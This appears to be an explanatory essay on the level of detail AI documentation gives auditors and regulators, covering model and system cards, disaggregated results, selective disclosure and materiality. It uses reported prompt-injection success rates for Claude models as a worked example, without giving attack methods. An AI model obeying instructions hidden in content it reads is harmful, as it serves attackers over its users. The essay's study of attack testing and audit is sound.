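# Level of detail in AI system documentation for audit and regulatory review

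## The documents, their readers and what level of detail means

Developers describe their AI systems in model cards, system cards, safety cases and technical files. Auditors and regulators use these documents to judge whether a system is safe and complies with the law, and whether the developer's claims about it are true. Most regulatory audits of AI systems rely on documentation as their main evidence, according to *PASTA* (2026), a paper on checking systems against several policies at once. Each document leaves out most of what the developer knows, and how much it should contain depends on who will read it and why.

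A single test result can be reported at different levels of detail. In October 2026 the developer Anthropic released a small language model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic had tested how well it resists prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. On its public Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) first says in one sentence that the new model did substantially better than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. A manager deciding whether to switch models may need nothing more. Anthropic then gives figures, which fit in a small table.

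| Where the model was working | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| All environments | 7.1% |
| Writing code | 0.2% |
| Using software tools | 4.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 24.4% |

A company that wants the model to click through web pages for its customers needs the last row, because the rate there is more than three times the overall rate. It also needs to know that these rates are for the model alone, without the protections Anthropic adds in its products.

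The test logs give more detail than the table. For a test like this, they would record the hidden instruction in each attempt, the steps the model took and whether the attack was judged to have worked. Few readers would want the logs, but an auditor would, to check that successes were counted correctly. The logs might also explain why the table gives 7.1% when the plain average of the three separate rates is about 9.5%. Unequal numbers of test scenarios in the three environments would account for the gap, but the summary doesn't give those numbers.

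### Four kinds of document

A model card is a short, structured document that describes one trained model, its intended uses, its test results and its limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. The developer writes the card and normally publishes it for a mixed readership. In *Model Cards*, Google says it expects the cards to be useful to companies, regulators and end users. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated each model.

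A system card is a longer report that a developer writes and publishes about a released AI product, covering its models, safeguards and safety tests. Its readers include researchers, business customers, journalists and regulators. OpenAI describes the system card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce their safety risks before deployment.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer writes it for whoever must accept or reject that conclusion, usually a regulator or a senior decision-maker, and need not publish it. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In such industries, engineers maintain the case from the start of development until they take the system out of service.

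Technical documentation is the file on a system or model that a law, most prominently the European Union's AI Act, requires its provider to keep for the authorities to read. The provider writes it, and the public normally does not see it.

A document's name is a poor guide to its contents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards for whole products beside a "model card" for a single image classifier, while Google DeepMind uses "model card" for both its largest and smallest models. A more reliable distinction is between documents that describe a system and documents that argue for a conclusion about it. Model cards and system cards mostly describe. As *Policy Cards* (2025) points out, they cover how the developer trained or tested a system, but not which rules it must obey in use. A safety case argues for a conclusion, so its reader can check whether each piece of evidence supports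 it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a definition in which the developer identifies hazards, models risk scenarios and assesses the countermeasures to show that the product stays below a risk threshold set by the regulator.

### Auditors and regulators

An auditor checks claims against evidence. A regulator decides whether a system or its provider meets a rule, and what to do if it does not.

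*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the auditor's work into confirming specific claims, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training, and measuring the company's systems and practices against a standard. An auditor reviewing the 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 could count the successes in the logs again, or could ask whether 15 attempts is a fair test of what a determined attacker would do. Both activities require information that the public does not have. Brundage and colleagues want independent third-party auditors to have deep, secure access to such information, and they present auditing as a complement to regulation.

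An auditor may conclude that a company falls short of a standard, but that conclusion does not force anyone to act. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the United States agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, treats accountability as a chain. Information about a system supports independent assessments of it, and both lead to consequences, which may come from regulation, the market or liability in court. Auditors work in the middle of this chain and regulators mostly at its end. NTIA therefore recommended that federal agencies require both independent audits and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems.

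The division is less clear in practice. A regulator's own inspectors may do an auditor's work, and a regulator may also rely on an auditor's report without seeing the underlying evidence. That report has its own level of detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full text to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders receive a summary or a version with sensitive passages removed.

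### What reviewers use the documents for

How much detail an auditor or regulator needs from a document depends on their task, which may be quite different even for readers with the same job title.

- **Screening many systems.** The reader sorts a large number of systems to find the few that deserve a closer look. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that easily searchable fields help readers pick out candidates for further investigation.
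- **Comparing two systems.** The reader needs results from the same tests under the same conditions. Anthropic's own summaries show how easily this fails: its entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 features political even-handedness and honesty, and its entry for Haiku 5.5 features election integrity and the safety of the model as an agent. Apart from the catastrophic-risk assessments, the two entries have no main heading in common.
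- **Approving one system.** A customer, a company board or an authority decides whether a particular system may go into a particular use.
- **Checking compliance.** The reader goes through a rule item by item and looks for evidence that the provider has met each one.
- **Repeating a test.** Auditors call this reperformance: they run a test or procedure again to see whether the reported result comes out again.
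- **Investigating an incident.** After something has gone wrong, the reader has to establish which version was running, what had changed since the tests and what the system received and produced.

The last two tasks rely heavily on records that a developer may never publish. *AI System Documentation* (2024), a chapter of NTIA's accountability report, collects comments from companies and civil-society groups that make this point. The accounting firm PwC listed what an audit requires: the organisation's governance structure, the development process, the model's architecture and configuration, the training data and any processing of it, the results of tests throughout development, and the design of the controls. As an easily applied minimum, Audit AI proposed that developers keep everything needed to train the model again, including the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements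 of a training run. For incidents, a third commenter wanted companies that deploy a system to record what they deployed, what had changed since development and what problems they met.

Audit AI's standard is demanding, but it would not serve every purpose. A developer could retrain a model exactly from its records and still be unable to explain an incident if nobody had kept the inputs and outputs from that day.

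### Four dimensions

A description's level of detail is how much it includes of what is known about a system. "More detail" can therefore mean at least four things, and a reviewer who asks for it should specify which.

- Scope: which parts of the system, its use and its risks the description covers. A report on prompt injection and election misinformation has a wider scope than a report on prompt injection alone.
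- Resolution: how finely the description divides what it covers. The 7.1% for all environments has low resolution, and the three separate rates have more.
- Precision: how exactly the description states a single fact. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts" is less precise than a count.
- Depth: how far a reader can follow a claim back towards the raw evidence. A bare percentage has almost none, a percentage with a reference to a full account of the test has some, and a percentage with the logs attached has a great deal.

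The example for precision comes from a second prompt-injection test of Haiku 5.5, in which an automated attacker had trained against earlier Claude models. Anthropic reports 54 scenarios with 200 runs each, or 10,800 attempts, so "fewer than 1 in 1,000" could mean anywhere from zero to ten successes. The difference hardly matters to most readers, but an investigator would want to know the exact number and read each successful attempt.

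These dimensions vary independently. Anthropic also publishes a capability index, a single score that combines many tests, and puts Sonnet 5.5 at 167.93 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 at 169.12. Two decimal places make the score very precise, but its resolution is as low as possible because one number covers every test. Precision can also make a result seem more significant than it is. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of 300 legitimate questions about elections, which is one question. The older model refused none, and Anthropic notes that the difference is within the margin of error.

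Length is a weak guide to any of the four. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is 212 pages long and, as VentureBeat reports, breaks down the success rate of prompt injection by working environment, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. This is high resolution, but not depth. A report can cover dozens of risks this way, and its readers still can't recalculate any of the percentages if the developer withholds the logs.

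A long document can still be vague in places. In *System Card*, a note on the 120-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Willison (2025) observed that the card was nearly three times as long as the one for an earlier model and opened with "the expected vague description of the training data". Short documents more often fail on scope or depth. When Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, Fortune reported that at least one specialist in AI governance called its information on safety tests "meager". Six pages is little space to document a whole model, though it would have been ample for the method and full results of one test.

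### Fitting the document to its audience

In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), another chapter of the accountability report, NTIA found that developers who claimed to follow the same template were producing very different documents. The chapter compares several. Meta's card for its LLaMA model divided the training data among seven sources and gave a percentage for each, beginning with 67% from CCNet, a collection of web pages. For LLaMA 2, Meta described the data only as a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from its own products. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, the computing power used to train it or how its dataset was constructed. BigScience, a research project, described its BLOOMZ model in three documents: a concise model card, a detailed card for the dataset and a technical paper on the training method.

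NTIA accepted that the systems themselves might justify some of these differences, but complained that readers could not tell when they did. If a card omits information about training data, the developer may be hiding something, may not know, or may have judged the matter unimportant, and the card looks the same in all three cases. Many commenters wanted standard formats for this reason, and NTIA agreed that standardisation mattered.

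A standard format can still allow different documents for different readers. NTIA held that the content and form of a disclosure will depend on its audience, which may be affected people, users, experts, developers or regulators. The government might receive information about large training runs in confidence, while the public might get a brief, easily compared summary like the nutrition label on food. In *Standardize and encourage information production*, NTIA adds the level of risk as a second consideration and asks for plain language in anything addressed to the public.

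The comments behind this position show how many kinds of reader the same few documents were supposed to serve. Mozilla thought model cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, wanted documents that let experts evaluate a model's impact, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards that an average person could understand. Researchers at Berkeley warned that long model cards and system cards, though important, did not serve users or affected people. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) concludes that no single text can meet all of these demands, because technical reports of more than 50 pages suit researchers but shut out other readers, while a file compiled to prove compliance may give little practical help to a company deploying the system.

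Amironesei and Dunietz reach much the same view in the NIST draft. They expect public documents to be less comprehensive than those for customers or regulators, especially where trade secrets or personal information are involved, and they advise writers to fit breadth, depth and precision to what the audience wants to act on. Unnecessary material makes the useful parts harder to find. They think separate versions for different audiences would help, as would a clear structure that lets readers skip what they do not need. But each extra version takes more work to write and maintain, and a more thorough document is harder to keep current as the model changes.

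## What a summary loses and how the reader's task decides what to keep

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a model that screens chest X-rays for signs of disease, and a regulator must decide whether hospitals may use it. The regulator requires the model to be right at least 90% of the time in every group of patients. In the company's test, the model was right in 96% of 9,000 cases from group A and 76% of 1,000 cases from group B. That is 9,400 correct answers out of 10,000, so the company can truthfully write that its model is right 94% of the time. But the model falls 14 percentage points short of the requirement for group B, and a regulator who sees only the 94% figure cannot know that.

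### Four ways of losing detail

The company lost the decisive fact by averaging. Abstraction, omission and rounding can also remove detail from a description, and some of these losses are much easier than others to detect from the document alone.

Averaging replaces several results with one, which lowers the resolution. Readers can usually tell that a figure is an average, since a single figure for 10,000 patients has to be one, but they can't tell how far the separate results lie from it. For example, if a model is 94% accurate overall on 9,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, its accuracy could be 100% in group A and 40% in group B, or 93.3% in group A and 100% in group B.

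Abstraction describes what a part of the system does and leaves out how it does it. The company might write that a quality check rejects unusable images. That check could be a second model, a technician or a simple limit on brightness. A reader can see that the mechanism is missing but can't tell whether it matters. It might matter a good deal here, because if the scanners in group B's hospitals produce darker images, a brightness limit would reject more of them, and the 94% would cover only the patients whose images got through.

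Omission leaves a subject out altogether, and a reader who has only the document normally cannot detect it. If the company had also tested the model on children, with poor results, a report on adults would read the same as if no one had run that test. NTIA's complaint about missing training data concerned an omission. A standard form makes an omission visible if it has a place for the missing item, because the writer has to fill the place or leave it blank.

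Rounding lowers precision and is the easiest loss to detect, because the number of digits shows how large the error can be. A figure of 90% for group B, rounded to the nearest whole percent, means between 895 and 904 correct answers out of 1,000. That is close enough for most purposes, but the rule requires 900, so this regulator would need the exact count. A phrase such as "around 90%" doesn't show how large the error can be.

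### Levels of abstraction

*The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, defines exact terms for choosing between several descriptions of one thing. An observable is a variable with a definite set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The X-ray model can be described at a level with one observable, its overall accuracy, or at a level with two, its accuracy in group A and its accuracy in group B.

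Floridi's main example is wine, for which the right description depends on what the reader needs to do. Someone tasting it attends to bouquet, sweetness, acidity and tannin. Someone ordering it needs the maker, region, vintage, supplier and price, and couldn't place the order from even a perfect tasting sheet. Someone keeping a cellar needs to know when to drink the wine, what temperature to serve it at and how many bottles are left.

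The same point applies to the values of a single observable, such as the state of a traffic light. In Rome, "red, amber or green" describes it well enough for ordinary use. In Oxford, the lights show red and amber together for part of the cycle, so the description needs a fourth value, and an engineer building the light needs a wavelength. Floridi holds that how well a set of values fits depends on context and use. A level can still be plainly wrong for a given purpose, as the three Roman values are for an Oxford driver and the 94% is for a rule about groups.

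A level of detail that is too coarse can also make a system look more random than it is. Floridi imagines watching a game of chess from an angle that shows only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen by chance, though nothing in the game is random. Similarly, the 94% figure makes every patient seem to face the same 6% chance of a wrong result, when the chance is 4% in group A and 24% in group B.

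In the chess example, a second view along the rows restores the whole game because an observer can follow each piece through both views. Two summary tables of test results often cannot be combined in this way. Suppose a developer reports 90% accuracy for men and women in one table, and for younger and older patients in another. The model could be 90% accurate for every combination of sex and age. If the four combinations are equal in size, it could also be right for every young woman and every older man but for only 80% of young men and older women. The tables do not show which entries belong to the same patient. Test logs with one line per patient keep that connection.

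Observables also need a clear interpretation. In Floridi's example, two people record height as a number, one in feet and the other in metres, so they use the same variable for different observables. Two developers could likewise both report "accuracy" but mean different things, since one might count an X-ray the model left unclassified as an error while the other drops it from the test. A reader comparing the two products needs to know how each developer defines accuracy more than they need the figures to another decimal place.

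A companion paper, Floridi's *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, defines a gradient of abstractions as a set of levels with explicit relations between their observables. A summary, a table and a set of logs could form such a gradient if the reader has the information needed to relate each one to the next. For the X-ray model, the group sizes provide that information, because a reader who knows that there were 9,000 and 1,000 cases can calculate the 94% from the two separate rates. Anthropic's prompt-injection figures for Haiku 5.5 lacked this connection.

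The method doesn't tell a writer which observables to choose. *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014) examines whether it is clear enough what a level is and how to specify one. When a regulator will use a document to make a decision, the writer can work out much of the specification from that decision.

### The price of detail

The regulator can make the decision from the two group figures, but not from the average alone. A model card could report both figures as a disaggregated result in two lines. A regulator who already has the average and the group sizes needs only group B's figure, since group A's must be at least 93.3%.

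The value of those two lines depends on how much a mistake would matter. Suppose that 20% of systems showing 94% overall fail the rule. Approving a failing system causes a loss of 100 units through harm to patients, and refusing a good one causes a loss of 20 units through missed benefits. Without the table, approving all these systems causes an average loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units per system, and refusing them all causes an average loss of 0.8 × 20 = 16. The regulator should therefore refuse them, although four out of five are good.

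If the table is accurate, the regulator approves the good systems, refuses the failing ones and loses only the effort of reading. The table is therefore worth up to 16 per system.

The test logs are a harder case. Suppose reading them carries a loss of 5 and shows for certain whether the table is right. If the table is surely true, the logs cannot change the decision, so there is no reason to read them. If a table that shows a pass may be false, approving based on it carries an expected loss of 100 times the chance that the table is false. The logs are worth reading once that chance exceeds 5%.

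| Chance that a passing table is false | Approve without the logs | Refuse without the logs | Read the logs, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 2% | 2 | 19.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| 80% | 80 | 4 | 5 |

At 80%, the table is so unreliable that the regulator is better off refusing immediately. The logs are worthwhile only between 5% and 75%, where the regulator is in real doubt.

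A 5% chance of a false table implies a good deal of misreporting among developers of failing systems. Among 100 systems with a 94% average, 80 are good and 20 fail. If four of the failing systems come with a false passing table, 4.8% of the 84 passing tables are false, which is too few to justify the regulator reading the logs. With five false tables, the share rises to 5.9%, which is enough. In this example, the logs become worth reading when roughly one in five developers of failing systems misreports the result, whether by fraud or by error. An auditor could provide the same kind of assurance by rerunning the test, which would have its own cost.

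Regulators seldom know these probabilities and costs. But even rough guesses show whether a request for more detail makes sense, because to make them, the person asking has to name a decision that the detail could change.

### When finer information cannot hurt

A theorem from statistics seems to favour the longest document available. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares procedures for learning about something unknown. One procedure is more informative than another if, however serious each kind of mistake is, a reader can use it to reach any level of risk that the other allows. QuantEcon's teaching text *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent test, which is whether someone with the finer information can produce the coarser information from it, adding randomness if necessary.

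The table of two groups passes this test against the 94% average because a reader can work out that average from the table and the group sizes. A reader who doesn't need the separate figures can ignore them and use the average. The logs pass the test against the table for the same reason. More detailed information therefore never hurts a reader who can use it without extra effort.

In many pairs of documents, neither contains enough information to derive the other. For example, a reader can't calculate accuracy by hospital from accuracy by patient group, or the reverse. Neither table is more detailed than the other, so the choice between them has to depend on the reader's task. A regulator applying a rule about patient groups needs the results by group, while a health service deciding where to install the model first may prefer the results by hospital.

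The words "free of charge" also exclude most real reading, because reading takes time. Reading the logs in the example takes 5 units of time. If a table takes 1 unit, a regulator could instead use that time to read the tables for five different systems, each of which saves up to 16.

Using fine detail properly takes skill as well as time. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time for every group of patients, and its developer reports results for 20 groups of 50 patients each. By chance alone, the model will score below 90% in at least one group more than half the time. Blackwell's ideal reader would allow for this, but an official who applied the 90% rule mechanically to every group would refuse many good systems. That official would do better with fewer, larger groups, or with a margin of error beside each figure.

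### Writers who choose what to show

Blackwell's result takes the sources of information as given. But whoever writes a system card or a technical file decides what goes into it, and often has a strong interest in the reader's decision. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) starts with an investor considering shares in a company. The company's officers choose what to show the investor. They present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast that their own investment bankers have reviewed and an impressive demonstration of the technology, all of which may be true.

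In theory, a sceptical reader can defeat this kind of selection. Suppose five developers know their systems' accuracy for group B: 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 85%. The developers with 95% and 90% gain by publishing. Buyers then assume that the silent ones average 80%, so the developer with 85% publishes too, and after that the developer with 80%. Only the developer with 75% stays silent, and buyers can infer that its result is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It requires that publishing cost little, that buyers can verify what a developer publishes, and that buyers treat silence as bad news.

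*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that unravelling also stops when buyers are unsure what the developer knows. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each level of accuracy, and only one of each pair has tested group B separately. The developers who scored 80% and 75% can stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from the five who have no result to publish. Those seven average about 83%, so buyers who see no figure will assume 83%, and neither weak developer gains by publishing. A law requiring every developer to run the test would help even if publication stayed voluntary, because developers could no longer pass off a bad result as a missing one.

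Someone who must publish every result honestly can still choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation but can choose what to investigate. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so she acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30 if the investigation reveals the whole truth. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows the investigation was designed this way, but she still convicts all 60 because half of them are guilty.

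The same reasoning applies to the X-ray rule. With the costs given earlier, the regulator will approve a system if its chance of failing is no more than one in six. If the developers can choose a test that all 80 good systems and 16 of the 20 failing ones pass, exactly one in six of the 96 passing systems is a failing one, so the regulator approves them all. The average cost is 0.16 × 100 = 16, the same as if the regulator had refused every system without reading the reports. The developers get 96 approvals instead of none, but the regulator is no better off, even though all 100 reports are honest. With results by group, only 80 systems would have passed.

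This is the extreme case, in which the developers know the regulator's costs and can tune the test precisely. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model also assumes that no one can hide a result after seeing it, whereas a real developer may run several tests and publish only the most flattering. A regulator can prevent both tuning and selective publication by specifying the test and the groups in advance, and can at least limit the damage by asking for a list of every test the developer ran.

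### Concealment by excess detail

A writer can also hide information by publishing it with a lot of other material. In *Managing Opacity*, Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) argue that making more information visible can leave an organisation harder to understand. They treat visibility as a combination of the extent to which information is recorded and kept, approved for release, and accessible to outsiders. When all three are high, important facts may get lost in the volume by accident, which they call inadvertent opacity. In strategic opacity, an organisation deliberately surrounds information it has to disclose with so much trivial material that readers give up or look elsewhere. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how often either happens.

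*Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford's article on algorithmic accountability, lists this kind of concealment among ten limits of transparency. The typical case is an organisation that responds to a request for records by printing out everything it has. Its wider objection is that people can see a system without knowing how it works or being able to govern it, so more disclosure may not help even when nobody intends to deceive.

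The X-ray example shows that excess detail is most dangerous when a regulator approves by default, because a developer can then gain by burying a bad result. Suppose the table of groups is somewhere in a 400-page file with no index, and checking each page counts as a loss of 0.1. On average the regulator would look through 200 pages, a loss of 20, to find a table worth at most 16, so it does better not to look. This regulator refuses systems when in doubt, so burying the table harms developers whose systems pass and doesn't help the others. But if only 10% of systems failed the rule, approving everything would mean a loss of 10 and refusing everything a loss of 18, so a regulator who did not look would approve. A developer with a failing system could then publish the damning table in full, deep in the file, and still get approval.

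Much of the harm that seems to come from too much detail comes from poor arrangement, and an index is an easy remedy. If it lets the regulator go straight to the right page, the search effort falls from 20 to 0.1 or 0.2, and the other 399 pages do no harm. Stohl and colleagues' account of access supports this reply. They argue that readers need to know what information exists and how someone has classified it, and they describe the library of the London School of Economics in the early 1970s, where one of three catalogues listed books in order of arrival. The books were all there, but a reader could find one only by going through the titles.

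A good summary helps in a similar way, though it gives the writer another chance to choose what readers see. Stohl and colleagues describe organisations that brief chosen audiences before releasing the full material, so that people feel they already know the contents and examine them less closely. A summary at the front of a long system card could have the same effect. It is safer if the summary gives the page where the evidence for each claim appears and the index covers the whole file, including tests that went badly and passages the developer withheld.

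An index works best for readers who know what they are looking for, such as an official checking a rule about groups. An incident investigator will still have to search, because they may not know which of ten thousand log entries matters until late in the inquiry.

### Materiality

Accountants have long used materiality to decide what a report may leave out. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains that information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. Because the test covers obscuring, a company can fail it with a document that contains every relevant fact.

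Allison-Hope and Wallace, who have both worked for decades on corporate sustainability reporting, applied the idea to AI companies in September 2026. They argue that what counts as material depends on the decision and the reader's expertise. Benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. In company reports, they think lists of programmes and practices are less often material than high-level information about where the serious risks lie, what the company's strategy is, and who in management and on the board is responsible for risk. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule, using the same topics and methods each year, which would make it harder to drop a measure after a bad result.

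Wallace and Allison-Hope have an interest in the recommendations their article promotes. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, which published the draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include Partnership on AI. But the argument that materiality depends on the decision doesn't rest on those recommendations, and it agrees with the calculation for the X-ray model. Group B's 76% is material to a regulator with a rule about groups, because it turns an approval into a refusal. The model's parameter count is not material to that decision, though it might be to a regulator whose rule depends on a model's size.

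Materiality is less useful when a document has many kinds of reader. Financial reports have a recognised main audience, investors, whereas the same system card may go to researchers, customers and several regulators. A developer that chooses customers as its main users could decide in good faith that the results for a small group of patients are immaterial, and a regulator would then miss a figure it needed. The developer also makes the first judgement about what is material, and an outsider who sees only the finished report can't check what was left out. An auditor with access to the underlying records could review that judgement, provided the developer had recorded what it left out and why.

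## Model cards as short descriptions for many readers

A model card serves many kinds of reader, with no main one whose decisions could determine which details are material. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) lists seven groups who might use one: AI practitioners, developers of competing models, software developers who build on a model's output, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, people with some knowledge of machine learning who want to adapt one, and people affected by its decisions. Yet the paper proposes cards of only one or two pages, which cover many topics briefly.

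The model cards that developers publish today come from the format that Mitchell and her colleagues, most of them at Google, presented at a conference in January 2019.

### The nine sections

The model card format has nine sections, which developers may adapt to their model and readers. Most sections help with several review tasks, and the table lists the task that each section seems to help with most.

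| Section | What the developer writes | Review task |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence and a contact address | Investigating an incident |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope | Screening many systems |
| Factors | The groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change performance, and which of them the developer tested | Approving one system |
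| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, any decision thresholds and the uncertainty | Comparing two systems |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it processed them | Repeating a test |
| Training data | The same information for the training data or, failing that, at least how groups are distributed in it | Checking compliance |
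| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Approving one system |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, who might suffer them and what the developer did about them | Checking compliance |
| Caveats and recommendations | Further tests needed, groups missing from the test data and advice on use | Approving one system |

The paper includes a complete card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The intended-use section lists entertainment, help for blind people and sorting photos. It excludes detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training pictures judged facial expressions rather than feelings. An employer hoping to measure job applicants' moods could reject the model after reading that line.

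The section on factors is the best protection against omissions. A developer has to list the factors that could foreseeably matter, then the factors it tested, and explain any difference. For the smile detector, the first list contains gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The second contains only gender and age, because those were the labels available in CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity pictures. Comparing the lists shows readers that six factors were not tested, but it can reveal only factors the developer thought of and chose to list.

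The metrics section matters because people can disagree about which errors are worse. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where those who run the system want it to miss as few people as possible, while those under surveillance want as few false alarms as possible. A single accuracy score would hide this conflict, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all the error rates and explaining which the developer prioritized.

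A model card can include less detail about training data than about test data. Mitchell and colleagues want test datasets to be available to outsiders. For the smile detector, an auditor with access to the model could download the test pictures and repeat the test. They want training data described just as fully, but accept much less detail when it is proprietary or confidential. Their second example card, for a model that scores how toxic an online comment is likely to seem, describes the training data as proprietary and names only a few sources, such as comments from Wikipedia and the New York Times. They also say the model details section should not force a company to reveal its training techniques.

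The toxicity card also shows why the version number is important, because it gives results for both the first and fifth versions of the model. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed much more evenly. Someone investigating a complaint about a deleted comment would get the wrong answer from a card for the wrong version. The results are given in pinned AUC, a specialised statistic that measures how well the model separates toxic from harmless comments about each group. This suits an engineer, but few of the people whose comments the model scores would understand it.

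Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and that standardising cards was unlikely, at least in the near term, to prevent misleading results. They therefore wanted other checks, including third-party audits.

### Why the results are broken down

The main reason to report disaggregated results is that, as in the X-ray example, a good average can hide a bad result for a small group. Mitchell and colleagues had real cases in mind. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems, which were already in use, made more errors on darker-skinned women. A card with results by skin type would have let customers find the problem before buying a system.

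Other industries had also learned to test for differences between groups. Crash tests began to include dummies with typically female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants had led to overdoses in women. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring clinical trial results broken down by groups such as age, race and gender.

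Results for single characteristics may still hide problems for people who share several of them. In a 1976 lawsuit, Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The court noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so the figures for women and for Black employees both looked acceptable while Black women had no chance of a job. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for intersectional results, which cover combinations such as older men or Black women.

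In the smile detector's card, the results for age and gender combined show that an unusually large share of the pictures of older men that the model marks as smiling show no smile. For men as a whole, the model misses smiles more often than for women. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may be a poor choice for a diverse audience but useful for finding "fun moments" in a photo collection, where a false alarm does little harm.

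The format includes confidence intervals where possible, because results for small groups can differ by chance. It also requires labels for each person's group. For characteristics such as race and gender, Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people chose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

### Data Cards and three grades of question

One or two pages can't hold everything a reader might need to know about a dataset. In 2022 Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson of Google proposed Data Cards, which document a dataset through three layers of questions. Telescopic questions cover features that many datasets share, so the answers give an overview and are easy to compare. Periscopic questions cover the particular dataset's technical details. Microscopic questions cover the human decisions, assumptions and policies that shaped it, which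 a reader could not discover by looking at the data.

For example, a telescopic question about CelebA would be whether the dataset labels people by gender. It does, and knowing that is enough for an official who is screening datasets for sensitive information.

A periscopic question would be what the labels are and where they came from. According to the smile detector's card, the labels are "male" and "not male", and outside annotators assigned them by looking at the pictures. The detector's results for women are therefore results for people whom the annotators did not see as male. A regulator would need to know this to decide whether the results satisfy a rule about sex discrimination.

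At the microscopic level, a reader could ask why there were only two values, what instructions the annotators had and what they did when they were unsure. The smile detector's card says that annotators followed a set of examples and refers readers to the dataset's original paper for the rest. An auditor would want the full answer, because if annotators often mislabelled older women as men, the mislabelling might partly explain the high error rate for older men.

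Readers can stop at whichever level answers their question. But even the most detailed answers are the developer's own account, and an auditor who doubts them would need the labels and the original instructions.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), a proposal for documentation that would fit European Union rules, builds on both formats. It moves information about data from the model card to a separate data card, which leaves more room in each, but a reviewer has to use both. The EU's Model Documentation Form goes further and assigns different items to different recipients.

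### What published cards contain

Most published model cards are on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share more than two million models. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of its cards in a 2024 study, published before most of today's models existed. They found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Reviewers need the last two because a decision to approve a model needs to rest on known weaknesses and test results.

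More recent studies are much smaller but examine the text more closely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face. For each of 11 topics, it recorded whether the card gave specific information, only mentioned the topic or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and fairness, but often only in general terms. About 60% named uses that were out of scope. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its results.

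These rates measure whether a card covers a topic. A card that reported only one overall score could count as covering evaluation metrics, so the 90% figure doesn't show how many cards reported results by group.

Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section titles in the cards and in documents from five leading developers. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 titles, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. The name of the 2019 format has spread more widely than its structure. A person reading one card can cope with an unfamiliar heading, but an official screening thousands of models with software needs the same fact in the same place.

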